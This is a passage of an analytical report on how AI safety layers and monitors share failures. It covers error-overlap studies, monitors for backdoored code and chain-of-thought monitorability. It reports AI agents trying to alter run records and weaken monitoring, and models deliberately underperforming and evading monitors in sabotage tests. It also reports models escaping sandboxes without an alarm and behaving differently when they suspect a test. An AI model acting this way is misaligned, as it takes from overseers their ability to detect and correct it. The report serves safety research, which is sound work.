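In all three rows, a test of layer 1 alone shows the same drop in its miss rate, from 20% to 8%. If attacks that are hard for layer 2 are also hard for layer 1 to learn, the outcome will be between the first two rows. The lab could move toward the third row by giving extra weight to attacks that layer 2 misses when training layer 1. This applies boosting across layers instead of within an ensemble.

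The table keeps the attacks fixed, but the loop also produces stronger attackers, which may succeed against models they never trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4.1 and tested it on three smaller models from Microsoft, Meta and Google. It succeeded on 82% to 93% of harmful goals, about as often as against GPT-4.1. With success rates this high, the models would share most of their failures even if they failed independently, so the result is weak evidence of a common blind spot. It does suggest that a layer left out of the loop could face much harder attacks than those the lab first tested it on.

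## Surveys of how often models and monitors make the same mistakes

Safeguards already share some mistakes before one is trained against another, and the training changes this overlap. Several studies have measured the overlap between language models that were not trained against each other. Their results provide a baseline for the training experiments and test the common assumption that models from different developers fail on different cases.

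### The same wrong answers from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. The data covered 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

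Two models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if they come from different developers. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

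Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, two accurate models tend to give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models.

Some overlaps are hard to predict from public information. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

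Programs written by AI agents show a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisited Knight and Leveson's question with agents that wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. A correlation between failures could be calculated for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. Programs written by different agents also often failed on exactly the same tests.

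*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that using different vendors is weak evidence that models fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation between failures again whenever a model is updated. Redundancy still helps somewhat. In one experiment the paper cites, a majority vote among three agent-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

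### When every model fails at once

Kim and colleagues measured what happens when two models are both wrong. A lab with several monitors also needs to know the joint miss rate, which is how often all the monitors miss the same thing.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine language-model judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula in the section on ensembles, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. In about half of the shared errors, all nine wrongly chose the label "contradiction", so much of the overlap came from a common bias toward that label.

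*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful acts, and each pair shares 20 misses. The number of acts that all three miss could be anything from 0 to 20, even though every pairwise statistic stays the same.

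Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The gap was absent for two models and grew as Chen added more. He attributes it to questions that cause every model to fail, much like the common-cause term in the beta-factor model. With only 17 such questions, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the true rate was probably between 1.7 and 3.4 times the 2.1% prediction.

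Question format made a large difference. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when it was multiple-choice, but all of them failed on 10 of the 79 when they had to write their own answers. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so errors shared by the graders could have affected this count. But multiple-choice questions let some models guess correctly, which hides questions that none of them knew how to answer. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate catches few attacks by luck, so the written answers are probably the better guide to monitoring.

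### Twenty-four monitors and one set of backdoors

The most direct evidence on monitors comes from *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026). In an earlier study, Koran and colleagues built twelve monitors from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompts and fine-tuning. They selected diverse five-monitor ensembles by looking for low average correlation between the monitors' scores, and 94.6% of these ensembles did better than one call to the stronger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. Jha tested whether this correlation is a good guide for choosing ensembles, and whether it helps to use monitors from different lineages, meaning families of models with separate pretraining.

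Jha used 24 open models from nine lineages, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each judged 1,375 solutions to programming problems, 172 of which contained a backdoor, so they passed the visible tests but failed on a hidden input. He removed all comments from the code because they often named the backdoor. He measured skill with a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates up to 10%, on which random guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitors scored from 0.028 to 0.803.

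More skilled monitors agreed more with the rest of the group. The rank correlation between a monitor's skill and its average agreement with the others was 0.84. Jha measured agreement as the correlation between two monitors' scores on the backdoored solutions. To explain the pattern, he divided each monitor's standardized score on attack *i* into two parts:

*sₘ*(*i*) = *λₘ* *d*(*i*) + *eₘ*(*i*).

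Here *d*(*i*) is how easy the attack is for monitors in general to detect, which Jha estimated from the average score of the monitors outside the pair. *λₘ* is how closely monitor *m* follows this shared detectability, and *eₘ*(*i*) is the monitor's idiosyncratic error. If *d* is scaled to a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the errors, the agreement between monitors *m* and *n* is

*λₘ* *λₙ* + Cov(*eₘ*, *eₙ*).

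Two pairs of monitors can therefore have the same agreement for different reasons. If both monitors in a pair have a *λ* of 0.6 and their errors have a covariance of 0.04, their agreement is 0.6² + 0.04 = 0.40. If both have a *λ* of 0.2 and their errors have a covariance of 0.36, their agreement is also 0.2² + 0.36 = 0.40. The first pair agrees mainly because both monitors recognize the easier attacks, and the second mainly because its monitors make similar errors.

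Jha averaged the two monitors' scores in each of the 276 possible pairs and measured the gain over the better monitor alone. The table shows how this gain was related to each part of the agreement.

| Part of the agreement | Rank correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| Shared detectability | −0.25 |
| Idiosyncratic error | +0.26 |
| Total | +0.05 |

The signal and error parts of agreement nearly cancel, so choosing pairs of monitors by their total agreement is little better than choosing at random. The two parts had opposite signs in seven of Jha's eight evaluations, although those evaluations share most of their monitors.

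The +0.26 does not establish that similar errors help a pair, and Jha declines to draw any causal conclusion from the signs. On average, combining two monitors made detection worse than using the better one alone, by 0.013 in the least skilled quarter of pairs and by 0.175 in the most skilled, so a higher "gain" often meant a smaller loss. Skilled pairs lost more and also shared more detectability, which alone could explain the negative sign.

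"Idiosyncratic error" is also different from a missed attack. If an attack is hard for every monitor to detect, its *d*(*i*) is low, and the monitors' shared failure to detect it counts as shared detectability. *d* plays the role of θ in the Eckhardt–Lee model, with the sign reversed. A lab can't avoid shared misses simply by choosing monitors with a low *λ*, because a monitor that doesn't respond to what makes attacks detectable is not much use.

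Selecting monitors for low agreement also failed. Jha chose groups of three monitors using one set of attacks, then tested the groups on backdoors written by six AI models. Groups chosen only for diversity scored 0.068, barely above chance, compared with 0.723 for groups chosen only for skill and 0.733 for the single monitor that had looked best beforehand.

However, these groups averaged their members' scores, whereas in a full stack any layer can stop an action. A weak monitor can lower an average, but in a full stack it can only add catches, though it also adds false alarms. Jha's results are therefore stronger evidence against averaging a good monitor with a poor one than against stacking them.

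### A lineage effect that disappeared

Jha found no measurable benefit from pairing monitors of different lineages. The test kept one monitor in each pair fixed and compared partners of similar skill from the same lineage and from others. Partners from other lineages lowered the detection score by 0.008, equivalent to about one attack in the test, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). A benefit of about that size could have gone unnoticed.

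An earlier version of the study found that lineage affected agreement. Among its 22 monitors, agreement was 0.104 higher within lineages than between them (*p* = 0.037). After Jha added two monitors from lineages whose existing members had performed near chance, the gap fell to 0.064 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.18).

One of the new monitors, Mistral-Small-24B, was fairly skilled, and skilled monitors tend to agree with each other regardless of lineage, so adding it raised the average agreement between lineages. The original gap had partly reflected which lineages happened to include good monitors. Jha concludes that such figures describe the particular group of monitors tested. This caution also applies to his own null result.

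The 276 pairs come from only 24 monitors, so they are far from independent. An earlier analysis that treated them as independent produced apparently significant lineage effects, but these disappeared when Jha tested for them by shuffling the lineage labels among the monitors.

### Diversity scores that mostly measure accuracy

Other audits from 2026 found that common measures of diversity depend heavily on how accurate the models are. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined five of them. One, which he calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong. It satisfies the identity

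strict diversity = 2 × average error rate − share that both get wrong.

Two models that get the same 40 of 100 questions wrong have a strict diversity of 0.40, even though neither is ever right where the other is wrong. Two models that each get 10 questions wrong, with no overlap, score only 0.20. Across three benchmarks, the rank correlation between this measure and the average error rate was between 0.967 and 0.991, so a lab that chose the most "diverse" models would mostly be choosing the least accurate ones.

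Donghwan Kim also tested every group of three models. A majority vote beat the group's best model in 9.95% of groups on one benchmark, 4.68% on another and 0.61% on a third. Yet in every group, at least one of the other two models correctly answered some question that the best one got wrong. Voting lost much of this potential benefit because the two weaker models outvoted the best model when it was correct about three to four times as often as they corrected it when it was wrong.

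Ordinary correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a redundant layer look useful. Suppose monitor 1 catches 90% of attacks, and monitor 2 catches 50%, all of which monitor 1 also catches. Monitor 2 adds nothing, but the correlation between their results is only 0.33, the highest value possible given their different catch rates. If two monitors with the same correlation each catch 90% of attacks, the second catches 60% of the attacks the first misses.

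Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, corrects for this by dividing the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. Let *p* be the share of cases the better model gets right, *q* the share the other gets right, and *c* the share both get right. The adjusted correlation is

φ_adj = (*c* − *pq*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)).

φ_adj equals 1 when the weaker model corrects none of the stronger model's errors, and 0 when the two are independent. For monitors, the probability that the weaker one misses something the stronger one has missed is 1 − *q*(1 − φ_adj), where *q* is the weaker monitor's overall catch rate. In the example, φ_adj is 1 for the redundant pair and 0.33 for the useful one.

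Ali tested ordinary and adjusted correlation on pairs drawn from ten open models, using a weighted vote. Ordinary correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a second model helped. Adjusted correlation explained 67% on a large set of science questions, but only 18% on a smaller set and 8% on digital forensics tasks, where gaps in accuracy mattered more. No single measure was reliable on all three sets.

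### Whether different developers' models fail differently

In all the surveys, models from different developers still share many errors, but the results differ on how much switching developers reduces this overlap. The table compares Chen's correlations between errors on questions with Jha's correlations between suspicion scores on attacks.

| Test | Same family or lineage | Different families or lineages |
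|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Jha, 22 monitors | 0.247 | 0.142 |
| Jha, 24 monitors | 0.232 | 0.168 |

Every gap has the same sign, and Jha's final gap of 0.064 is about as large as Chen's 0.069 on mixed questions. Kim and colleagues, who tested far more models, also found a positive effect of sharing a developer. Probably a different developer slightly reduces overlap and Jha had too few monitors to detect so small an effect. The figures in the right-hand column matter more to a lab, and they are far from zero.

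Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor than the developer's name. They compared the responses of 38 models from 20 providers to 100 open-ended prompts, using a file compressor. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of response *x*, and *xy* is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

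[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

If two responses compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,900 together, the distance between them is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. Responses that share more patterns compress better together, so the distance between them is smaller. The researchers repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response shuffled, then removed the part of the distance that length and byte frequencies could explain. They interpret the rest as a sign of how differently two models generate text.

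Pairs with a greater distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The correlation between distance and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost none of the variation in shared wrong answers. The correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used stronger models to measure meaning, though it weakened less for some other versions of their distance measure.

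The most diverse groups of five by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. They also had about 0.4 fewer questions per 100 that all five members got wrong. The improvement is real but small, which Tieman and Markou suggest is partly because there is little diversity across the 20 providers.

This seems to conflict with Jha's finding that selecting for diversity doesn't help, but Tieman and Markou compared groups of equal accuracy, while Jha let selection trade skill for diversity and compared the results with the best single monitor. Chen's results are consistent with both findings. Combining models indiscriminately usually did worse than using the best one, but three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one benchmark. On another,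 where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, whereas Jha found almost no relationship between skill and the error part of agreement. The difference may arise because Kim and colleagues' measure includes questions that are hard for every model, while Jha's error part excludes attacks that are hard for every model. Both results are consistent with better models converging on the same remaining hard cases.

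None of these baselines includes training against a monitor, but they make it less surprising that when Wong and colleagues trained a policy against one judge, judges from three other developers lost accuracy.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

For methods of training a model to be safe, there are no comparable measurements. Dung and Mai instead judged, from the literature and their own reasoning, whether each of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

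- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the loss of performance or other costs that safety requires.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- **Narrow training:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
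- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
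| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique might fail under that condition. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations directly. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, people divide hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models and train a stronger model on the results.

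The techniques in the first three rows share five conditions, partly because they all adjust a pretrained model through feedback. Debate and representation engineering share only one, so Dung and Mai suggest combining them if they are compatible. Developers are least likely to pay for the techniques with the fewest weaknesses.

These entries are judgments, and some are disputable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as having no problem with deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. The number of conditions two techniques share also doesn't give the probability that they fail together, because some conditions are much more likely than others, and techniques vulnerable to the same condition may fail on different cases. The analysis leaves out monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider a promising addition because it differs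 so much from the other techniques.

### An adversary that can combine weaknesses

A reader of Foom magazine's article about the paper objected that correlations don't matter when a defense faces an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The reader conceded that analyzing correlations might help with current systems, and the article's author accepted the criticism.

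The objection is right that a low correlation on ordinary cases offers no guarantee. Suppose two layers each independently miss 10% of the ways to carry out a harmful act, so 1% of the ways get past both. An adversary who finds one of these can use it every time, and both layers then miss all of that adversary's acts. The image classifiers in the section on ensembles failed this way when attackers targeted the whole group.

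Overlap still matters, though. An adversary can combine two weaknesses only if a single act can exploit both, and if no such act exists, the layered defense holds. If one does exist, an adversary searching at random takes longer to find it when the layers overlap less. In this example, the adversary would trigger an average of 99 alarms before succeeding, compared with 9 if the layers missed exactly the same 10%.

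Reinforcement learning can search in a similar way without any intent to evade. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the policy wrote 256 answers at each training step. If 1% of a policy's answers were harmful and got past two monitors, more than 90% of steps would contain at least one such answer. If both monitors' verdicts were part of the reward, training could reinforce those answers immediately, and the monitors' alarms during training would act as training data instead of warnings. If one monitor were left out of the reward, the reward would not directly favor answers that evade both monitors over answers that evade only the one used in training.

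## What developers and government testers report from deployed systems

Most of the training experiments used small models and tasks with deliberate loopholes. Evidence about frontier systems comes mainly from their developers and from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests some models before release. Their reports describe the layers a developer uses and what those layers have in common. They also give figures on how much harder models have become to monitor through their chain of thought.

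### OpenAI's monitoring layers

In October 2026, OpenAI published an outline of how it monitors AI agents inside the company. Activation probes are layer 0, a model-based reviewer is layer 1, an investigative agent is layer 2 and automated investigation is layer 3. People then respond to what these layers find, ideally before an incident escalates.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, the company monitors Astra whenever it uses tools inside OpenAI. The monitoring system checks the full record of the agent's work, including its chain of thought, and alerts people who can stop the task. OpenAI added a similar system for outside customers, and it uses significant computing power.

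If the probes miss 20% of harmful acts and the reviewer independently misses 10%, 2% get past both in a full stack. In a cascade where the reviewer sees only what the probes flag and can dismiss those flags, 28% get through, because both layers must flag an act to catch it (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 caught). The reviewer in this cascade reduces false alarms but adds misses.

OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and runs red-team exercises. Recorded incidents are ones that someone noticed, so they may be easier to catch than those no one noticed. Simulated attacks can be harder to catch, but they include only what the testers or their attack models think of.

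The outline also covers how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to obfuscate or evade. OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. This would keep a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict out of the reward, but the verdict can still influence training indirectly. According to the system card, monitoring shows developers where to improve alignment. If they change the training each time a monitor flags a problem, they will tend to fix the problems that monitors detect and leave the others. A few such changes put far less pressure on a policy than a penalty on every flagged attempt, but both favor misbehavior that the monitors miss.

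### What the layers share

Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. Such a monitor may share pretraining data with the agent it watches and with the other monitors. In the surveys, models from the same developer shared somewhat more errors than models from different developers.

The layers also share inputs. The Astra tests used three kinds of monitor, all of which receive the instructions and other material given to the agent.

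| Monitor | Reads the CoT | Reads actions and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | Yes | No |
| Action-only | No | Yes |
| Full-context | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI uses a full-context monitor in deployment. It has more information than either of the other two monitors, but each piece of it is also available to at least one of them. If an agent's reasoning reveals nothing, the full-context monitor has to rely on the same actions as the action-only monitor. Probes read an agent's activations instead of its text, but training that changes the text can change the activations too.

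All these layers need an accurate record of what the agent did. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their run records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence of successful tampering with reasoning. But if several layers depend on the same records, losing those records would disable all of those layers at once, which is a common-cause failure.

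Gaps in coverage have the same effect. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards for Astra until teams brought it into compliance. If 2% of harmful acts occur in work that no monitor covers, the joint miss rate can't fall below 2%, no matter how good the layers are or how independently they fail elsewhere. This 2% floor is the common-cause term in the beta-factor model.

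Developers can also depend on one layer to evaluate another. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional one, but it uses the model's chain of thought to learn how its models are misaligned. A model that revealed less in its reasoning would be harder to monitor and could also look better aligned than it was.

### The drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

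OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at frontier scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. It measures monitorability by multiplying the share of misbehavior a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehavior and passes 90% of harmless cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

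In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. Researchers told the models how to write their reasoning and measured how often they complied. This rate, called CoT controllability, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still failed. A model that can't follow such an instruction may also be unable to keep its reasoning from revealing misbehavior.

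Six months later, Astra controlled its reasoning far more often. In the system card's comparison of texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words and word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures measure the change better than a comparison with the March range, which covers texts of various lengths.

Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The kind of monitor OpenAI uses in deployment did worse on Astra too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol. Shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since it appears between outputs of similar length. But monitors that read only actions did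 better on Astra than on earlier models.

When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. When the model had to solve a separate math problem covertly, a full-context monitor told to look for such problems always detected it. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This may be too optimistic, because a model can use written reasoning for parts of a harmful task that look harmless on their own.

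### Causes that involve no training against a monitor

Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and said that neither direct training pressure on the CoT nor architecture changes had caused it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes using two indirect measures, controllability and no-CoT capability. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can do a harmful task this way, a CoT monitor has little to read.

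| Cause | What it can increase | Needs a monitor in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | No-CoT capability | No |
| Some changes in architecture | No-CoT capability | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | No |
| Training on model-generated data | Controllability | No |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

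perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A model's perplexity falls from 10 to 5 when the probability it gives every correct token rises from 1/10 to 1/5. Pretraining normally aims to lower perplexity, so a developer can make a model harder to monitor just by improving it. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

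Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, the architectural change that attracted the most attention. An ordinary Transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through its layers once. A looped one passes it through some layers repeatedly, so the model can compute more before it writes the next token. This extra computation takes place in the activations, where a probe might read it but a CoT monitor can't. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

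The effect of reinforcement learning is less certain. Controllability fell with more of this training in OpenAI's March study, but the November study found that it can rise. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the tasks and rewards. If a model that has learned to reveal little in its reasoning generates training data, a new model trained on that data might also copy the habit, even if no monitor penalizes it.

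Astra differed from Sol in several of these ways at once, so OpenAI would need copies of Astra that differed in only one of them to measure how much each contributed to Astra's drop. The Aether study had a control run without a monitor penalty, but nobody has published results from an Astra with an ordinary architecture or different pretraining data. The November study supports Korbak's view that monitorability can fall without pressure on the CoT, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's drop came from each cause.

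### What UK government tests found

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI had warned in May that this could happen, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties have weakened faster than AISI anticipated.

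凤凰网 reports that in a test of mathematics without chain of thought (no-CoT), Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. AISI had cautioned in September that an earlier estimate for Astra might be too high if some of the problems had been in its training data.

In a second test, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often they would do this in ordinary use.

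In a third test, agents tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

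The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which Mythos refused to try. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure estimates how often the released model would escape.

OpenAI also relies on sandboxes to contain models during research, so this test measures the joint failure of two layers that developers use in practice. The rate is

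P(escape without alarm) = P(escape) × P(no alarm | escape).

If an earlier model escaped on 30% of attempts and the monitor missed half of those escapes, the joint rate would be 15%. If a newer model escaped on 90% of attempts and the monitor still missed half, the joint rate would rise to 45%. The sandbox would be less effective, but the monitor would be as good as before. The joint rate would also be 45% if the newer model escaped on half of attempts and the monitor missed 90% of those escapes. The combined defense would be weaker in either case, but a lab would need the two rates separately to decide which layer to repair.

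Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the previous version. Monitorability has fallen at more than one company, so one developer's error is unlikely to be the main explanation. Growing capability is a more plausible one, although the companies may also use similar training methods.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which affects the evidence about every layer. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one case that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning a monitor was present. If a model behaves better or reveals less when it suspects a test, a lab could misjudge the model's safety training, the chain-of-thought monitor and the action monitor for the same reason.

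### When reasoning text entered the reward

OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) in some reinforcement learning runs for models it had released. The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. In reinforcement learning, a grader is the program or model that scores each attempt. If the grader has access to the CoT, it may give a lower score to an attempt whose CoT shows that the model took a shortcut, and the developer is then unintentionally training against a CoT monitor.

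OpenAI's analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

The result is reassuring about these models, but it is weak evidence that grading the CoT is safe in general. The pressure on the CoT depends on how many attempts the grader scored after seeing the reasoning and how often the reasoning changed the score. Suppose the grader saw the reasoning in 5% of attempts, and this changed the score in 10% of those. Only 0.5% of attempts would create pressure, but that would be 50,000 attempts in a run of ten million. A list of affected models doesn't give either proportion. OpenAI expects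 that enough pressure on the CoT would reduce monitorability, and it has kept its policy of avoiding such grading while it works on better ways to prevent accidents.

Anthropic has also accidentally trained on its models' reasoning. This may explain why its earlier models had much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models of the time, but the two companies' models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

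The public record on keeping monitors out of training therefore differs by company. OpenAI has stated this as an aim and named models for which it failed to meet it. In Anthropic's accident, training also exposed reasoning to the reward. Google DeepMind's disclosure concerns lower monitorability, whatever its cause. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which researchers from all three companies helped write, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This recommendation is broader than a ban on grading reasoning because it also applies to architecture and data, but it doesn't commit developers to a particular limit.

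OpenAI's aim covers only the chain of thought. A developer could follow it and still penalize actions that a monitor flags, and training on outputs alone can make reasoning less informative. OpenAI is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation. The mutual-information reward that Anwar and colleagues tested fits that description.

### What fewer alarms can mean

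OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker. It reports that the success rate of attacks hidden in outside content, such as a web page, fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In a separate set of tests, Astra also improved against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so the gains don't come only from memorizing one attacker's methods.

The benefit to a stack could be smaller. Suppose a separate filter caught 90% of the attacks that succeeded against the earlier model, but catches only half of those that still succeed against Astra because the easier ones are gone. The share of attacks that get past both layers would fall from 0.377% to 0.105%, less than a fourfold improvement. To calculate the real figure, OpenAI would need the filter's miss rate on the attacks that still work.

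Counts of flagged behavior are harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol, but it was also harder to monitor. The table uses invented numbers of harmful acts and assumes no false alarms to show what could produce the same halving.

| Model | Share of harmful acts flagged | Harmful acts | Flags | Undetected |
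|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Astra, if monitoring works equally well | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Astra, if monitoring is somewhat worse | 60% | 67 | 40 | 27 |
| Astra, if monitoring is much worse | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including direct tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized tasks. This evidence makes what the last row describes less likely. However, the system card acknowledges that not observing failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable, and that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the results mean.

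OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Auditors may find some of the harmful acts that raised no alarm. The company's figures would still omit any that the monitors, the auditors and the people affected all missed, so labs in the second and fourth rows of the table could publish the same number of flags.

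## How a lab could measure whether its layers still fail separately

A reader of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about using misbehavior detectors in training, proposed a direct test of whether training makes safeguards fail together. A lab would train a model against one of several detection methods, then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehavior. The Aether experiments had a similar design, but their write-up, *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, does not address whether one monitor catches what another misses. To find out, a lab has to run all its monitors on the same harmful acts and count the acts that every monitor misses.

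### Train against one monitor and test the rest

The experiment could go as follows:

1. Before training starts, choose the monitors, their thresholds, the number of runs and the results that would count as a failure.
2. Train several copies of the starting model on the task reward alone, as a control. Train several more with a penalty from monitor 1. Change only the random seed within each group.
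3. Save each policy, with a sample of its work, at regular checkpoints.
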